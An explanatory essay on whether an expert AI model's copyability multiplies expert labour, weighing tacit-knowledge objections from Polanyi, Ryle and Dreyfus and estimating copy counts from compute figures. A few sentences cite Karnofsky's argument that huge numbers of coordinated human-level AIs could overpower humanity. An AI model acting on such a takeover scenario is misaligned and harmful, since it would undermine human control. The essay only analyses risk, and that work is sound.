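# Could copies of one AI model do the work of many experts? The copying argument and the tacit-knowledge objection

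## The claim that an expert AI can be copied, and the objection to it

According to the copying argument, once an AI model can do a skilled job as well as a human expert, its owner would soon have as many expert workers as they have computers to run them on, which could be thousands or millions. This is because a trained model is a file of numbers that its owner can duplicate at almost no cost. Critics reply that much of what experts know is tacit. Experts use this knowledge every day without having written it down, and perhaps couldn't write it down if asked. But critics mean different things by this, and some versions of the objection weaken the argument far more than others.

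Any competent programmer can read the code of a bank's payment system, but a senior engineer who has looked after it for twenty years also knows why the code is as it is. She knows that a strange two-hour delay exists because a partner bank used to send its files late, and that a check that looks redundant once caught a real fraud. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur called this understanding a "theory" of the program. He argued that the theory is the main product of programming and that the code is secondary. Someone who has the theory can justify each part of the program and see how a new demand fits into what already exists.

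Naur described a team extending another team's compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. The new team had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from the original team. In several major cases they still proposed clumsy patches that ignored features the documentation discussed at length, and the original team spotted the mistakes instantly. Other programmers later took over without the original team's advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

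### Weights, copies and context

A model's weights are the "numerical parameters" that help determine its output, according to the *Glossary* of NTIA, a US government telecommunications agency. Training sets these numbers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers first expose a model to billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine it with narrower sets of examples and with rewards for good answers. Running the finished model, called inference, does not require repeating this training.

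A copy, or instance, is one running session of the model. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described how the model is copied in a 2024 statement that the programmer Simon Willison reposted. Responding to users' complaints that Claude 3 was getting worse, Clinton said that tens of thousands of identical servers were all loading the same file, which never changed.

Copies do differ in their context, which is the request, files and notes each one has been given. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, a commentary on Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, points out that instances have separate contexts and share no memory. Many exist only briefly, to do one subtask, with no information about where it fits in the larger job. Two copies of a model at the bank could therefore have identical abilities even though only one had seen the note about the two-hour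 delay.

Naur thought that a new programmer could not learn the theory of a program by reading, and had to work closely with people who already had it, much as a music student learns by playing under supervision. When the bank's engineer retires, her successor may need years of this training. The bank then has one engineer, whose understanding differs somewhat from the first engineer's, and the next successor will take just as long to train. A model goes through the slow and expensive training only once, and a second copy starts with everything the first learned from it.

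### The argument in steps

The copying argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. One AI model reaches expert level in some job.
2. Its weights copy exactly, and the expertise in them copies too.
3. Each further copy costs only the computing power needed to run it.
4. The copies are all as good at the job as the first.
5. So the supply of expert labour in that job grows with computing power.

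The best-known version of the copying argument framed in terms of tacit knowledge is *What fully automated firms will look like*, a January 2025 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Patel asks what Google could do with a million AI software engineers equivalent to Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two of the most admired engineers in the field, with "all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact". Once a firm has one such engineer, he writes, "the marginal copy costs pennies". Because the firm can spread the cost of training over thousands of copies, it can afford to train them far more deeply than any human, until they intimately know every system the company relies on. It can also copy whole teams whose members already work well together.

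Patel labels all this as loose speculation and is 25% confident that it roughly describes how such firms will work. He assumes premise 1 even in that estimate, since the essay is about a future in which AI can already do basically anything a human can. The claim that tacit knowledge survives copying therefore needs almost no further argument, because a duplicate has whatever knowledge the original has in its weights. Patel says little in the essay about how the knowledge would get there in the first place.

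In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a similar possibility, repeating a definition of "powerful AI" from an earlier essay. He describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He expects many copies from the start because the computers that trained the model can switch to running it, and he estimates that clusters of around 2027 could run millions of instances. These could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do. He calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and to convey the danger he asks readers to imagine 50 million such people appearing somewhere in the world.

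Most of Amodei's definition concerns general ability, such as proving theorems or writing difficult software from scratch. This differs from knowing particular facts, such as why one bank's payment system has a two-hour delay. Amodei partly allows for this difference by saying that his AI does its tasks as a smart employee would, "asking for clarification as necessary", but someone else must then have the answer.

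The argument matters for catastrophic risk because some threat scenarios don't require superhuman AI. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that a large enough number of AIs with human-level skill would suffice. If the copies turn out to be less expert than the argument assumes, or expert in only a few areas, those scenarios become somewhat less plausible.

### Three objections under one name

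Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people have put into words, formulas or instructions, or readily could. Tacit knowledge is what a person or group uses without having stated it, and perhaps without being able to. The distinction goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. David Hugh-Jones notes in *Training AI will take longer than you think* (2025), an essay on his blog Wyclif's Dust, that even mathematicians have unwritten tricks alongside their proven results. He adds that skilled physical work, negotiation and management depend much more heavily on tacit knowledge.

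**The acquisition objection** is that tacit expertise can't get into the first model, so there is no expert to copy. Critics who make this objection deny premise 1. Hugh-Jones argues that predicting text teaches a model what people have written down, and that the rest has to come from practice on tasks with right and wrong answers, where data are scarce and costly. He adds that nobody knows how well tacit skill carries over from one job to another, or even from a town planner's job in Leeds to the same job in Bristol. He expects a "slow grind" in which AI masters one field of expertise after another. Pathways AI's *Coasean Economics of Agent Swarms*, a 2026 essay on groups of AI agents, makes the related claim that even highly structured interviews with experts do not reliably get most of their tacit knowledge into text.

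Interviews may be the wrong method. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) argues that experts reveal tacit knowledge in their decisions even when they can't describe it, and that a language model can learn from those decisions and put the knowledge into words. The bank's engineer has left twenty years of comments on other people's code, which is a fairly rich record of her judgement, but it would contain nothing about a danger that never came up.

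AI companies are trying to get tacit knowledge from experts. CBS News' *AI is being taught how to do your job* (2026) reported that one firm, Mercor, had assembled more than 100,000 freelancers to teach models their trades, for pay that can range from $20 to $200 an hour. An Ohio law firm has worked with a Stanford laboratory to build AI personas from the experience of its senior lawyers. One of those lawyers, Kim Herlihy, thinks hers helps her prepare an opening statement but can't replace the person who gives it. The spending is evidence that text from the internet was not enough, but weaker evidence that the teaching works.

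Even if the acquisition objection is right, it may only delay the copying of expertise. Under the slow grind Hugh-Jones describes, a model's expertise in each field can still be copied once the model has mastered it. To refute the copying argument permanently, a critic would have to show that some expertise can never be encoded in a model's weights.

**The transfer objection** is that expertise is lost when it passes from one holder to another. In Naur's compiler example, a motivated team with full documentation still missed much of what the first team understood. Applied to AI, the objection amounts to denying premise 2, and it looks weak as a claim about duplicating a model. People lose expertise in a handover because one person has to turn it into words or demonstrations and another has to rebuild it from them. Duplicating a file involves neither step, so if the weights encode a hunch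 that nobody could explain, the duplicate has it too.

The objection has more force when knowledge is transferred by means other than exact copying. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one such student as keeping "much of" its teacher's ability. A copy that writes notes for another copy is producing documentation, with all the shortcomings Naur identified. Patel's essay goes well beyond premise 2 by imagining millions of copies pooling what each has learned, with their tacit knowledge perfectly preserved. That would require a very good method of merging, which exact file copying does not provide. Pathways AI is enthusiastic about the existing technique of averaging the weights of separately trained versions, but says only that it often recovers "a large fraction" of their combined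 performance.

**The location objection** is that part of expertise lies outside the expert, in a body, group or workplace, and so isn't copied with the expert. The bank's engineer is effective partly because she knows whom to call at the partner bank, and because her colleagues believe her when she tells them to leave the redundant check alone. Critics who raise this objection can accept that the weights copy perfectly, but they deny premise 4, that every copy will be as good at the job wherever its owner puts it to work. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (2026), a study of how knowledge workers share their expertise with AI systems, draws on earlier research that found working knowledge bound up with tools, relationships and organisational settings. *Hivemind* (2026), a design for AI agents that pass knowledge between colleagues, concedes part of the objection, although its designers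 had reason to claim more for their system. They think an AI's memory can begin to approximate only one of the three kinds of tacit knowledge that the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished, the kind found in individual practice and exchange, and that bodily skill and knowledge held collectively by a group remain out of reach.

The objection also weakens premise 3, because if every copy has to learn its workplace before it is useful there, the cost of a copy includes that learning. Patel himself moved some way towards this view within a year. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) still counts the sharing of knowledge across copies as a key advantage of AI, but he thinks people underrate how much most jobs depend on skills specific to a company and its circumstances, and he sees no robust and efficient way for AIs to learn those skills.

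In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, a 2026 post, Sean Goedecke reports watching agents form hypotheses about how a system works, test them and revise them, which he takes to be theory-building in Naur's sense. The agent loses that theory when the session ends, and the next session starts from nothing. Goedecke rejects about 80% of what his agents produce after a quick look, and only about a tenth of their output ends up in his own work. This is one engineer's experience with the tools available at the time. Still, his agents make working changes to programs they have never seen before, which is hard to reconcile with Naur's claim that rebuilding a program's theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible".

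The obvious reply to the location objection is that context is also a file that can be copied. If one copy spends a month learning the payment system and keeps good notes, the bank can start a hundred more from the same notes. Pathways AI describes two limits to this: the relevant material is often far longer than a model can take in at once, and some of the most important intuitions are very hard to write down.

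Continual learning, a model's ability to keep gaining lasting skills from its work after its main training, would avoid both limits by storing the month's lessons in the weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that informed people have disagreed widely about its prospects. Patel called the lack of it a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, while Amodei said it might be easier than it seems. Pathways AI, writing after July 2026, still described the continual learning in use as storing text files and feeding them back to the model.

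The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make a broader version of this reply in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They start from Friedrich Hayek's point that central planning fails because the knowledge it needs is scattered through the economy. They argue that powerful AI could codify local knowledge that was once tacit and inseparable from the people who held it. If they are right, the bank could own and copy the engineer's knowledge. It would still be knowledge of one bank's system, so copies that had mastered it would be beginners at another bank.

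### Whether identical experts add up

Apart from the tacit-knowledge objection, someone could accept all four premises and still question the conclusion, because a thousand identical experts may add less than a thousand varied ones. If the engineer's plan for replacing the payment system has a flaw she can't see, ten copies of her reviewing it are likely to miss it too. Pathways AI reports that companies building products on AI models often get better results by combining models from several providers, since each can make up for weaknesses in the others. Additional copies may also learn less from their work. A reader commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast site quotes Patel's guess that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal on the job, and the next thousand less.

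The copies need not stay identical. Amodei allows for groups of copies with extra training in particular tasks, and Patel's duplicated teams have members with complementary skills. Different contexts also produce some variety, since one copy can start from the regulator's complaints and another from the record of past failures. How much sameness matters probably depends on the work. A thousand banks would lose little by using identical engineers on their separate old payment systems, but a thousand copies working on one unsolved problem might spend most of their time having the same ideas.

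## Calculations of how many copies could run

Writers who speak of thousands or millions of AI experts usually get the number by estimating how much computing power a company will have and dividing it by how much one copy needs to do a person's work. They measure computing power in operations, the individual multiplications and additions that chips perform when they train or run a model.

### Karnofsky's division

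Holden Karnofsky published a simple version in 2022, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He used it to argue that human-level AIs could overpower humanity by numbers alone if they coordinated. He imagined a developer in about 2036 building one AI that could do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. Using a report by Ajeya Cotra on the computing power such an AI might need, he assumed that it would take 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run:

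10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of work

The computing power used to train the model could instead run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the number of people who work at Google, and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats this number as a starting point, since the copies could earn money and rent more chips.

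The number of copies is so large because a model processes trillions of words during training, and each word takes only about three times as much computation in training as it does afterwards. The computation used for one training run is therefore enough for the finished model to read or write trillions more words.

The 300 million years are the total work the copies could do, and the number that could run at once depends on how long training took. If it took 100 days, the same machines could run more than a billion copies at once for the next 100 days. Both of Karnofsky's inputs are very uncertain. He assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate, although he notes that using her central assumptions throughout would have produced even more copies.

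### Converting tokens into working days

Karnofsky was writing before ChatGPT existed, so he had to guess how much computing power an AI worker would need. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, had a real product to work from when it estimated in October 2025 how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run using GPT-5. It calculated this in tokens, the pieces of words that language models read and write, which average about three quarters of an English word.

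Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token output in two ways. The first started with OpenAI's chips for running models, which were equivalent to about 480,000 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) and could perform roughly 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which implies 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second started with the roughly 4 billion messages ChatGPT was sending each day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus another 25% from software that calls the model directly, that comes to 20 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's median estimate was 19 trillion.

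The number of tokens in a day's work is harder to estimate. People think at around 380 words a minute, so eight hours of thinking is about 240,000 tokens, and 19 trillion tokens would be the daily output of 80 million people. But a model may need many more tokens than a person to do the same task. On software tasks from the evaluator METR, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for what takes a human programmer an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens would match the daily work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and estimated 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

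Epoch AI calls this a speculative back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it covers only tasks that the model could already do. Most of the 19 trillion tokens behind the figure of 7 million workers were answers to customers, so OpenAI could not have put that many workers on a project of its own without nearly shutting down ChatGPT.

Other estimators have divided the available computing power by that of a human brain. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, OpenAI's hardware would have supported about 100,000 workers, some 70 times fewer than Epoch AI's figure. Using Karnofsky's estimate of 10^14 operations a second, the hardware would have supported about a million.

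Some data from Meta suggest that 240,000 tokens is too low an estimate for a day's work. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which it converts to about 1 million tokens of model output per employee per day. If a day's work took 240,000 tokens, each employee would have had the equivalent of about four extra colleagues. If it took 8 million, each would have had the equivalent of an eighth of a colleague. I find the higher estimate more plausible because Meta still employed 85,000 people.

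The evidence on cost supports the copying argument better. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour-long programming task for $1 to $10, while an engineer might cost $50 to $100. That is more than the pennies Patel wrote of, but cheap enough that an employer would want as many copies as it had suitable work for.

### Copies, speed and memory

How much work AI copies could do depends on their speed as well as their number. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates both for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027. In the first quarter, the leading company runs 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second each, about 20 times the speed of human thought. By the last quarter, it runs 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, although Dean's summary gives about a million copies at 50 times human speed. If a person's working day amounts to 240,000 tokens, the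 first-quarter copies would do as much work as 25 million people, because they are faster and run around the clock.

These copies use only 6% of the company's computing power. Dean keeps the share low because running more copies would leave them too few chips for their experiments.

An owner can trade the number of copies against their speed. Dean calculates the extremes for 1,000 chips of a kind he expects in 2027, running a model with 10 trillion parameters. After loading the weights, each chip has enough fast memory for 440 copies with 20,000 tokens of context each. The owner could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. A fast copy produces 30 times as many tokens per second as a slow one, but the chips' total output is about 15 times lower.

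The location objection also affects the count, because far fewer copies could run if each had to carry its workplace knowledge as context. A copy that has read the bank's incident notes and the history of its payment system needs more memory and computing than a copy given only a short question. Epoch AI modelled what the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 could do with Kimi K2.6, an open model about as capable as GPT-5. With 8,000 tokens of input per request, the chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, they could produce only 500 million. At 240,000 tokens a day per worker, that reduces the number of workers from 7 billion to 180 million. Epoch AI assumed that the model processes its whole input again for every request, so the reduction would be smaller for copies that reuse notes they have already processed.

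### The same division with 2026 figures

Karnofsky's 10^30 was a guess about the 2030s. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on his post, that many took far less.

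As an illustration, take 10^26 as a round number and assume 3×10^11 operations per token, which is within Epoch AI's range for GPT-5:

10^26 ÷ (3×10^11) ≈ 3.3×10^14 tokens

3.3×10^14 ÷ 240,000 ≈ 1.4 billion human working days

That is about 5.6 million people working for a year. Karnofsky assumes copies never rest, and counted his way the total is 1.3 million years, compared with his 300 million. The training run is 10,000 times smaller than the one he imagined, but running a copy at human speed also takes a fortieth of the compute he assumed.

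Other inputs give very different answers. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that the largest new models use perhaps 800 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, that would be 1.6×10^12 operations per token. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*, speculated that Anthropic trained Claude Mythos with around 10^27 operations. Anthropic says that outsiders often overestimate such figures, but the calculation is still worth trying with a larger training run.

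| Assumption changed | Human working days |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4 billion |
| 800,000 tokens per working day | 420 million |
| 8 million tokens per working day | 42 million |
| 1.6×10^12 operations per token | 260 million |
| 10^27 operations to train | 14 billion |

The number of tokens assumed per working day matters most, since it can shrink the estimate more than 30-fold. With 8 million tokens per day and the larger model, the estimate falls to about 8 million working days, or the work of 31,000 people for a year. That is far fewer than Karnofsky's several hundred million, but still about three times the number of people who worked at the leading AI companies in late 2025, by Epoch AI's rough count.

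The size of the training run is a poor basis for estimating the number of workers. If engineers learn to train the same model with a tenth of the operations, the estimate falls to a tenth as many workers, although the company has just as many chips as before. This has become a practical problem. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run, because training methods are improving so quickly. The developer would still need enormous computing power for experiments and for generating training data, and could use those chips to run copies instead.

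Starting from the hardware makes more sense. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s and OpenAI 1.7 million. If Anthropic's chips ran at 30% of their rated speed, they would perform 10^26 operations in about three days. A training run of that size takes a very small fraction of the computing the company could use to run copies.

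Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that both companies would have about four times as much computing power by the end of 2026. If OpenAI has grown that much and still uses half of its chips to run models, it now has about seven times the capacity behind the estimate of 7 million workers. That would be enough for about 50 million workers if nothing else had changed. Everything else has changed, including the models, so this figure is a guide to how much the hardware has grown, not a new estimate of the workforce.

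Fourfold growth probably can't last for many more years. OpenAI and Anthropic have been taking a growing share of the world's chips, and that share can't keep rising forever. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### Hours of work and expert work

All these calculations estimate the quantity of labour a company could run, not its quality. A smaller, less capable model would usually increase the number of workers, because it needs fewer operations per token. Karnofsky counts the workers as experts by assuming that the AI can do whatever a skilled remote worker can. Epoch AI assumes only that the work consists of tasks the model can already do, and says that people can do many other tasks that current AIs can't do with any amount of computing.

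The acquisition objection reduces the range of jobs the copies can do, not the number of copies that could run. If nobody has given the model the reason for a two-hour delay in a bank's payment system, running ten million copies won't supply it.

Some shortfalls in quality can be expressed as a reduction in the number of workers. Goedecke rejects about four fifths of what his coding agents produce, and a company that did the same would have to divide its count of digital workers by five. It would also have to pay people to check the work. If 7 million digital workers each handed in one piece of work a day, and a human expert spent one minute on each piece, checking would occupy nearly 15,000 experts full time.

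## Philosophical arguments that experts cannot state all they know

Every count of digital workers depends on the assumption that a model can become an expert. The main reason to doubt this is that experts are bad at saying what they know, which philosophers noticed long before anyone could copy a model. This was a problem because, for several decades, people usually gave computers skills by spelling out exactly what those skills consisted of.

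### Polanyi on faces and bicycles

*The Tacit Dimension* (Polanyi, 1966) starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd of thousands but cannot say how. Any description they gave would fit millions of others. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) mentions a British police file of 550 facial characteristics, such as eyes, lips and chins, from which a witness could assemble a likeness. The resulting picture was only one clue among several. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only after watching a film of him walking.

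Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. People have focal awareness of what they are attending to, such as a friend's face, and subsidiary awareness of what they rely on to attend to it, such as the spacing of her eyes. In his terms, we attend from the particulars to the whole. A blind man using a stick feels the kerb at its far end and hardly notices the jerks against his palm. He could notice them if he tried, but other particulars, such as the tension of the eye muscles when a sighted person looks at something, never reach consciousness. Attending to the particulars also tends to spoil the performance. For example, a pianist who concentrates on his fingers may have to stop playing.

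Skills work in the same way. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi wrote that skilled performers observe "rules which are not known as such to the person following them", a line that *Resonant Thoughts* (2020) quotes. His best-known case is the cyclist. When she starts to tip to one side she steers towards that side, and the curve brings her upright again. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, gives the rule for an angle of imbalance α, a speed v and a curve of radius r:

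r ∝ v²/α

A cyclist moving at 5 metres per second and tilting 6 degrees off balance has to steer along a curve with a radius of about 24 metres to stay up. Ordinary mechanics gives this figure, and shows that the radius is four times as large at twice the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and someone who had memorised it would still fall off, because she couldn't measure the angle, calculate the curve and turn the handlebars in time. Polanyi says such knowledge is "ineffectual, unless known tacitly".

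The cyclist example shows that a person can have a skill without knowing its rule, and that learning the rule doesn't give a person the skill. It doesn't show that the rule is impossible to state or to build into a machine, since physicists can state it and a machine with a good sensor and a fast motor could steer by it. Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the muscle movements in a skill, but pointed out that people had the skill before the study. He also thought such studies always leave something out, because the learner still has to find the knack of putting the movements together.

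Polanyi argues that teachers can pass on skills they cannot fully put into words because the pupil does part of the work. Medical students struggle for weeks to see the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. The teacher points and comments, but the student has to discover what the teacher is pointing at, and afterwards can't put it into words either. Words may still help students learn. According to *Tacit knowledge* (2020), chick-sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks into male and female, often learned with the aid of diagrams they later stopped needing.

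Polanyi's most ambitious claim is that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge. For example, someone who has memorized a driving manual but has never seen a car must still work out which parts the words refer to, then practise until they no longer have to think about the words. If Polanyi is right, a model that had learned only the words would lack the tacit knowledge needed to use them. His argument doesn't settle whether a model could gain that knowledge by training on enough text or enough attempts at a task.

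### Ryle's regress

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had already argued that skill can't consist entirely of knowing truths. In his 1945 lecture *Knowing How and Knowing That*, he imagined a clever chess player who gives a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent can then recite them all from memory but still plays stupidly.

Ryle was attacking the view that to act intelligently is to consult a truth about how to act and then apply it. His argument runs like this:

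1. Suppose that every intelligent act requires the agent first to consider a proposition about how to do it.
2. Considering a proposition is itself an act, and people can do it intelligently or stupidly. The chess player may call to mind a maxim that has nothing to do with his position.
3. So before considering that proposition intelligently, he must consider another one, about how to choose and apply maxims.
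4. The same is true of that proposition, and so on without end, so nobody could ever start to act intelligently.

People do act intelligently, so the supposition must be false.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that people often use what they know without considering it. Someone who turns a doorknob uses her knowledge that turning it opens the door, but she doesn't think about that proposition first. If we say she considers it automatically, then considering is no longer something she does well or badly, and the regress stops at step 2.

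They went on to argue that "knowing how" is a kind of "knowing that". On their account, a woman knows how to ride a bicycle if there is some way of riding that she knows to be a way for her to ride, and she thinks of it in a practical manner. She might be able to express this knowledge only by riding and saying "like this". Critics have objected that the "practical manner" brings back the ability Ryle was talking about.

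Both sides can agree that the bad chess player lacks something that more recitation wouldn't give him. Whether it is an ability or a truth grasped in a practical way, a good player has it because of the state he is in. The copying argument depends on what it would take to put a second player in that state, not on which side is right.

### Dreyfus and programs made of rules

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, applied similar ideas to computers in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and, with his brother Stuart, in *Mind over Machine* (1986). The brothers argued that people start by following rules and mostly stop doing so as they become experts. A learner driver changes gear at the speed his instructor taught him. With experience he recognises whole situations, and eventually he just sees what to do, which Dreyfus called skilled coping.

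The brothers offered some evidence for this. Air Force instructors taught trainee pilots to scan their instruments in a fixed order, but when psychologists tracked the instructors' eye movements, they found neither that order nor any other rule. The chess master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read to him at about one per second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, although the sums should have left him little attention for reasoning about his moves.

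If this is right, an expert who has to state her rules can only give the ones she used as a beginner. Dreyfus predicted that programs built from such rules would be competent at best, and he was mostly right about the "expert systems" of the 1970s and 1980s. Engineers built these by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into if-then rules. Some did useful work in narrow fields, but they handled cases the rules didn't cover badly. Extracting the rules was also so slow that engineers named the problem the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

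Dreyfus's argument was weaker where he assumed that a machine must work the way an expert does to match her results. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, which is nothing like how Kasparov played. According to ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don't Know Know-How*, Dreyfus also argued that expertise is so deeply embodied that even machines that learn from feedback could not achieve it.

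In *Knowing your robot*, Héder objects to arguments in which a critic names something that humans have and computers lack, then declares it necessary for real intelligence. He thinks Polanyi's ideas instead support the conclusion that autonomous robots are tacit knowers, at least on the level of animals, because they coordinate their behaviour from a central point of control and can explain very little of what they do.

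### Telling and copying

Polanyi, Ryle and Dreyfus all wrote about the limits of words and rules. A critic who concludes that nobody can copy a skill because the expert can't put it into words must also assume that each new person or system can acquire the skill only by rebuilding it. That assumption is true for people. The Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* describes apprenticeship as a far more effective way to gain tacit skill than instruction, but even an apprentice has to develop the skill in her own nervous system, because nobody can duplicate her master's.

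The owner of a model can duplicate the part that holds the skill. Call the weights W and the context x. The model then assigns a probability to each possible response y:

p(y | x, W)

If W′ is an exact copy of a model's weights W, then p(y | x, W′) = p(y | x, W) for every context x and response y. Two copies may still answer differently, because the software usually picks among likely responses at random and the hardware can introduce small rounding differences, but they are equally expert. This holds whether or not anyone can describe the model's skills, so copying the weights also copies skills that no one can put into words.

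A skill stored in a model's weights is arguably still tacit, even though the weights are all written down in a file. A person could read every weight and be no better at the job, just as someone can read the formula for balance and still be unable to ride a bicycle. The file is useful because a computer runs it. Someone could still call the skill explicit because the file is a complete written statement, but "explicit" would then no longer mean that a person could learn the skill by reading it.

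Polanyi might have objected to the comparison with people. Héder explains that he thought persons do not reduce to physics and chemistry, so he might have doubted that a perfect physical duplicate of a radiologist would be a radiologist. That doubt hardly applies to a language model, whose responses depend only on its weights, its context and the hardware and software that run it.

This answers the transfer objection for exact copies. It doesn't address the bodily and collective kinds of knowledge in Harry Collins's classification, and it doesn't help when one copy has to write notes for another, because notes can contain only what the copy can put into words.

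Even there, copies should have an advantage over people. Polanyi wrote in *Personal Knowledge* that the rules of an art can guide only someone who can fit them into practical knowledge of the art. A new engineer at the bank may have little of that knowledge. A second copy of the model has everything the first has except what the first picked up in its session, so the same note should help the copy more than it helps the engineer.

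How much the notes lose probably also depends on why the knowledge was unspoken. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, separate knowledge that a new question would bring out from knowledge that disappears when someone tries to spell it out, as the pianist's does. They base the distinction on the behaviour of a computer memory they designed, so applying it to human experts is an analogy, but it fits the bank fairly well. The engineer never mentioned the reason for the two-hour delay because nobody asked, and one sentence in a file would preserve it. But her sense that a proposed change looks dangerous may be lost if someone tries to turn it into a checklist.

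A recent episode in mathematics shows that an ability can be much easier to copy than to explain. In July 2026 someone using Anthropic's Fable model announced a counterexample to the three-dimensional case of the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about functions built from polynomials. As Chuma and colleagues recount, a brief calculation verifies it. But the mathematician Terence Tao remarked that, presented this way, it looked like a "massive miracle", and he wrote out a "digestion" of it as an exercise for himself. Anthropic could duplicate whatever judgement led the model to the counterexample by copying the weights, but mathematicians who wanted to understand the result had to work for it.

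### Getting the skill into the first model

None of this helps against the acquisition objection, since copies can't have a skill that the original never learned.

The economist David Autor gave this obstacle its modern name in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). A programmer who wants to automate a task has to specify the steps, but nobody knows the steps for many tasks that people do easily. Autor used the paradox to explain why computers had taken over much of the clerical and production work that followed set procedures, while employment had grown both in professional and managerial jobs and in low-paid work such as cleaning and catering. Workers in the growing jobs, from lawyers to cleaners, could not write out a procedure that would let a machine of that time replace them.

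Autor described two ways round the paradox. Engineers can simplify a workplace until explicit rules are enough, as they do on a production line, or they can let the machine infer the rule from examples. Suppose a programmer wants a computer to recognise chairs. If she lists features such as four legs and a back, she will miss some chairs and include other furniture. Instead, she can train a model on thousands of labelled pictures, without anyone stating what makes something a chair. The model guesses, the training program measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, and the process repeats.

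In 2014 Autor was unsure how far machine learning would go. He noted the worry that a machine comparing pictures of chairs would miss what makes an object a chair, which is that it is for sitting on. He thought the tools of the time were sometimes uncannily accurate but often only so-so. They have since improved much more than his paper suggested they would.

Polanyi's own evidence suggests why. The medical students learn from X-rays rather than from a theory of X-rays. He also cites an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, but couldn't identify them when questioned. Another psychologist, Eriksen, challenged the finding in 1956 and, by Polanyi's account, accepted it in 1960. The subjects had learned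 something they couldn't state, without anyone telling it to them. If experts get much of their skill from cases and feedback like this, a machine needs cases and feedback too, and the lack of a stated rule is no longer the obstacle.

The acquisition objection then reduces to Hugh-Jones's complaint that the right data are scarce. Games and formal proofs are the easiest cases, because a computer can make any number of attempts and check each one exactly.

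Polanyi held that people can't even see a problem without some tacit sense of what would solve it. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, replied in 1976 that they need only a way to generate candidate solutions and a test for recognising a correct one, with rules of thumb to guide the search. He thought that people could state those rules.

Chuma and colleagues judge this reply by the series of systems from AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, to AlphaProof, which proves theorems. In these systems, a learned network proposes moves or steps, an exact checker accepts or rejects them, and training feeds the results back to the network. Systems of this kind now prove open conjectures, so Simon was right that a generator and a test can be enough. But he was wrong about the rules of thumb, because learned preferences guide the search, and these remain tacit: they are stored in the network's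 weights, and nobody can put them into words.

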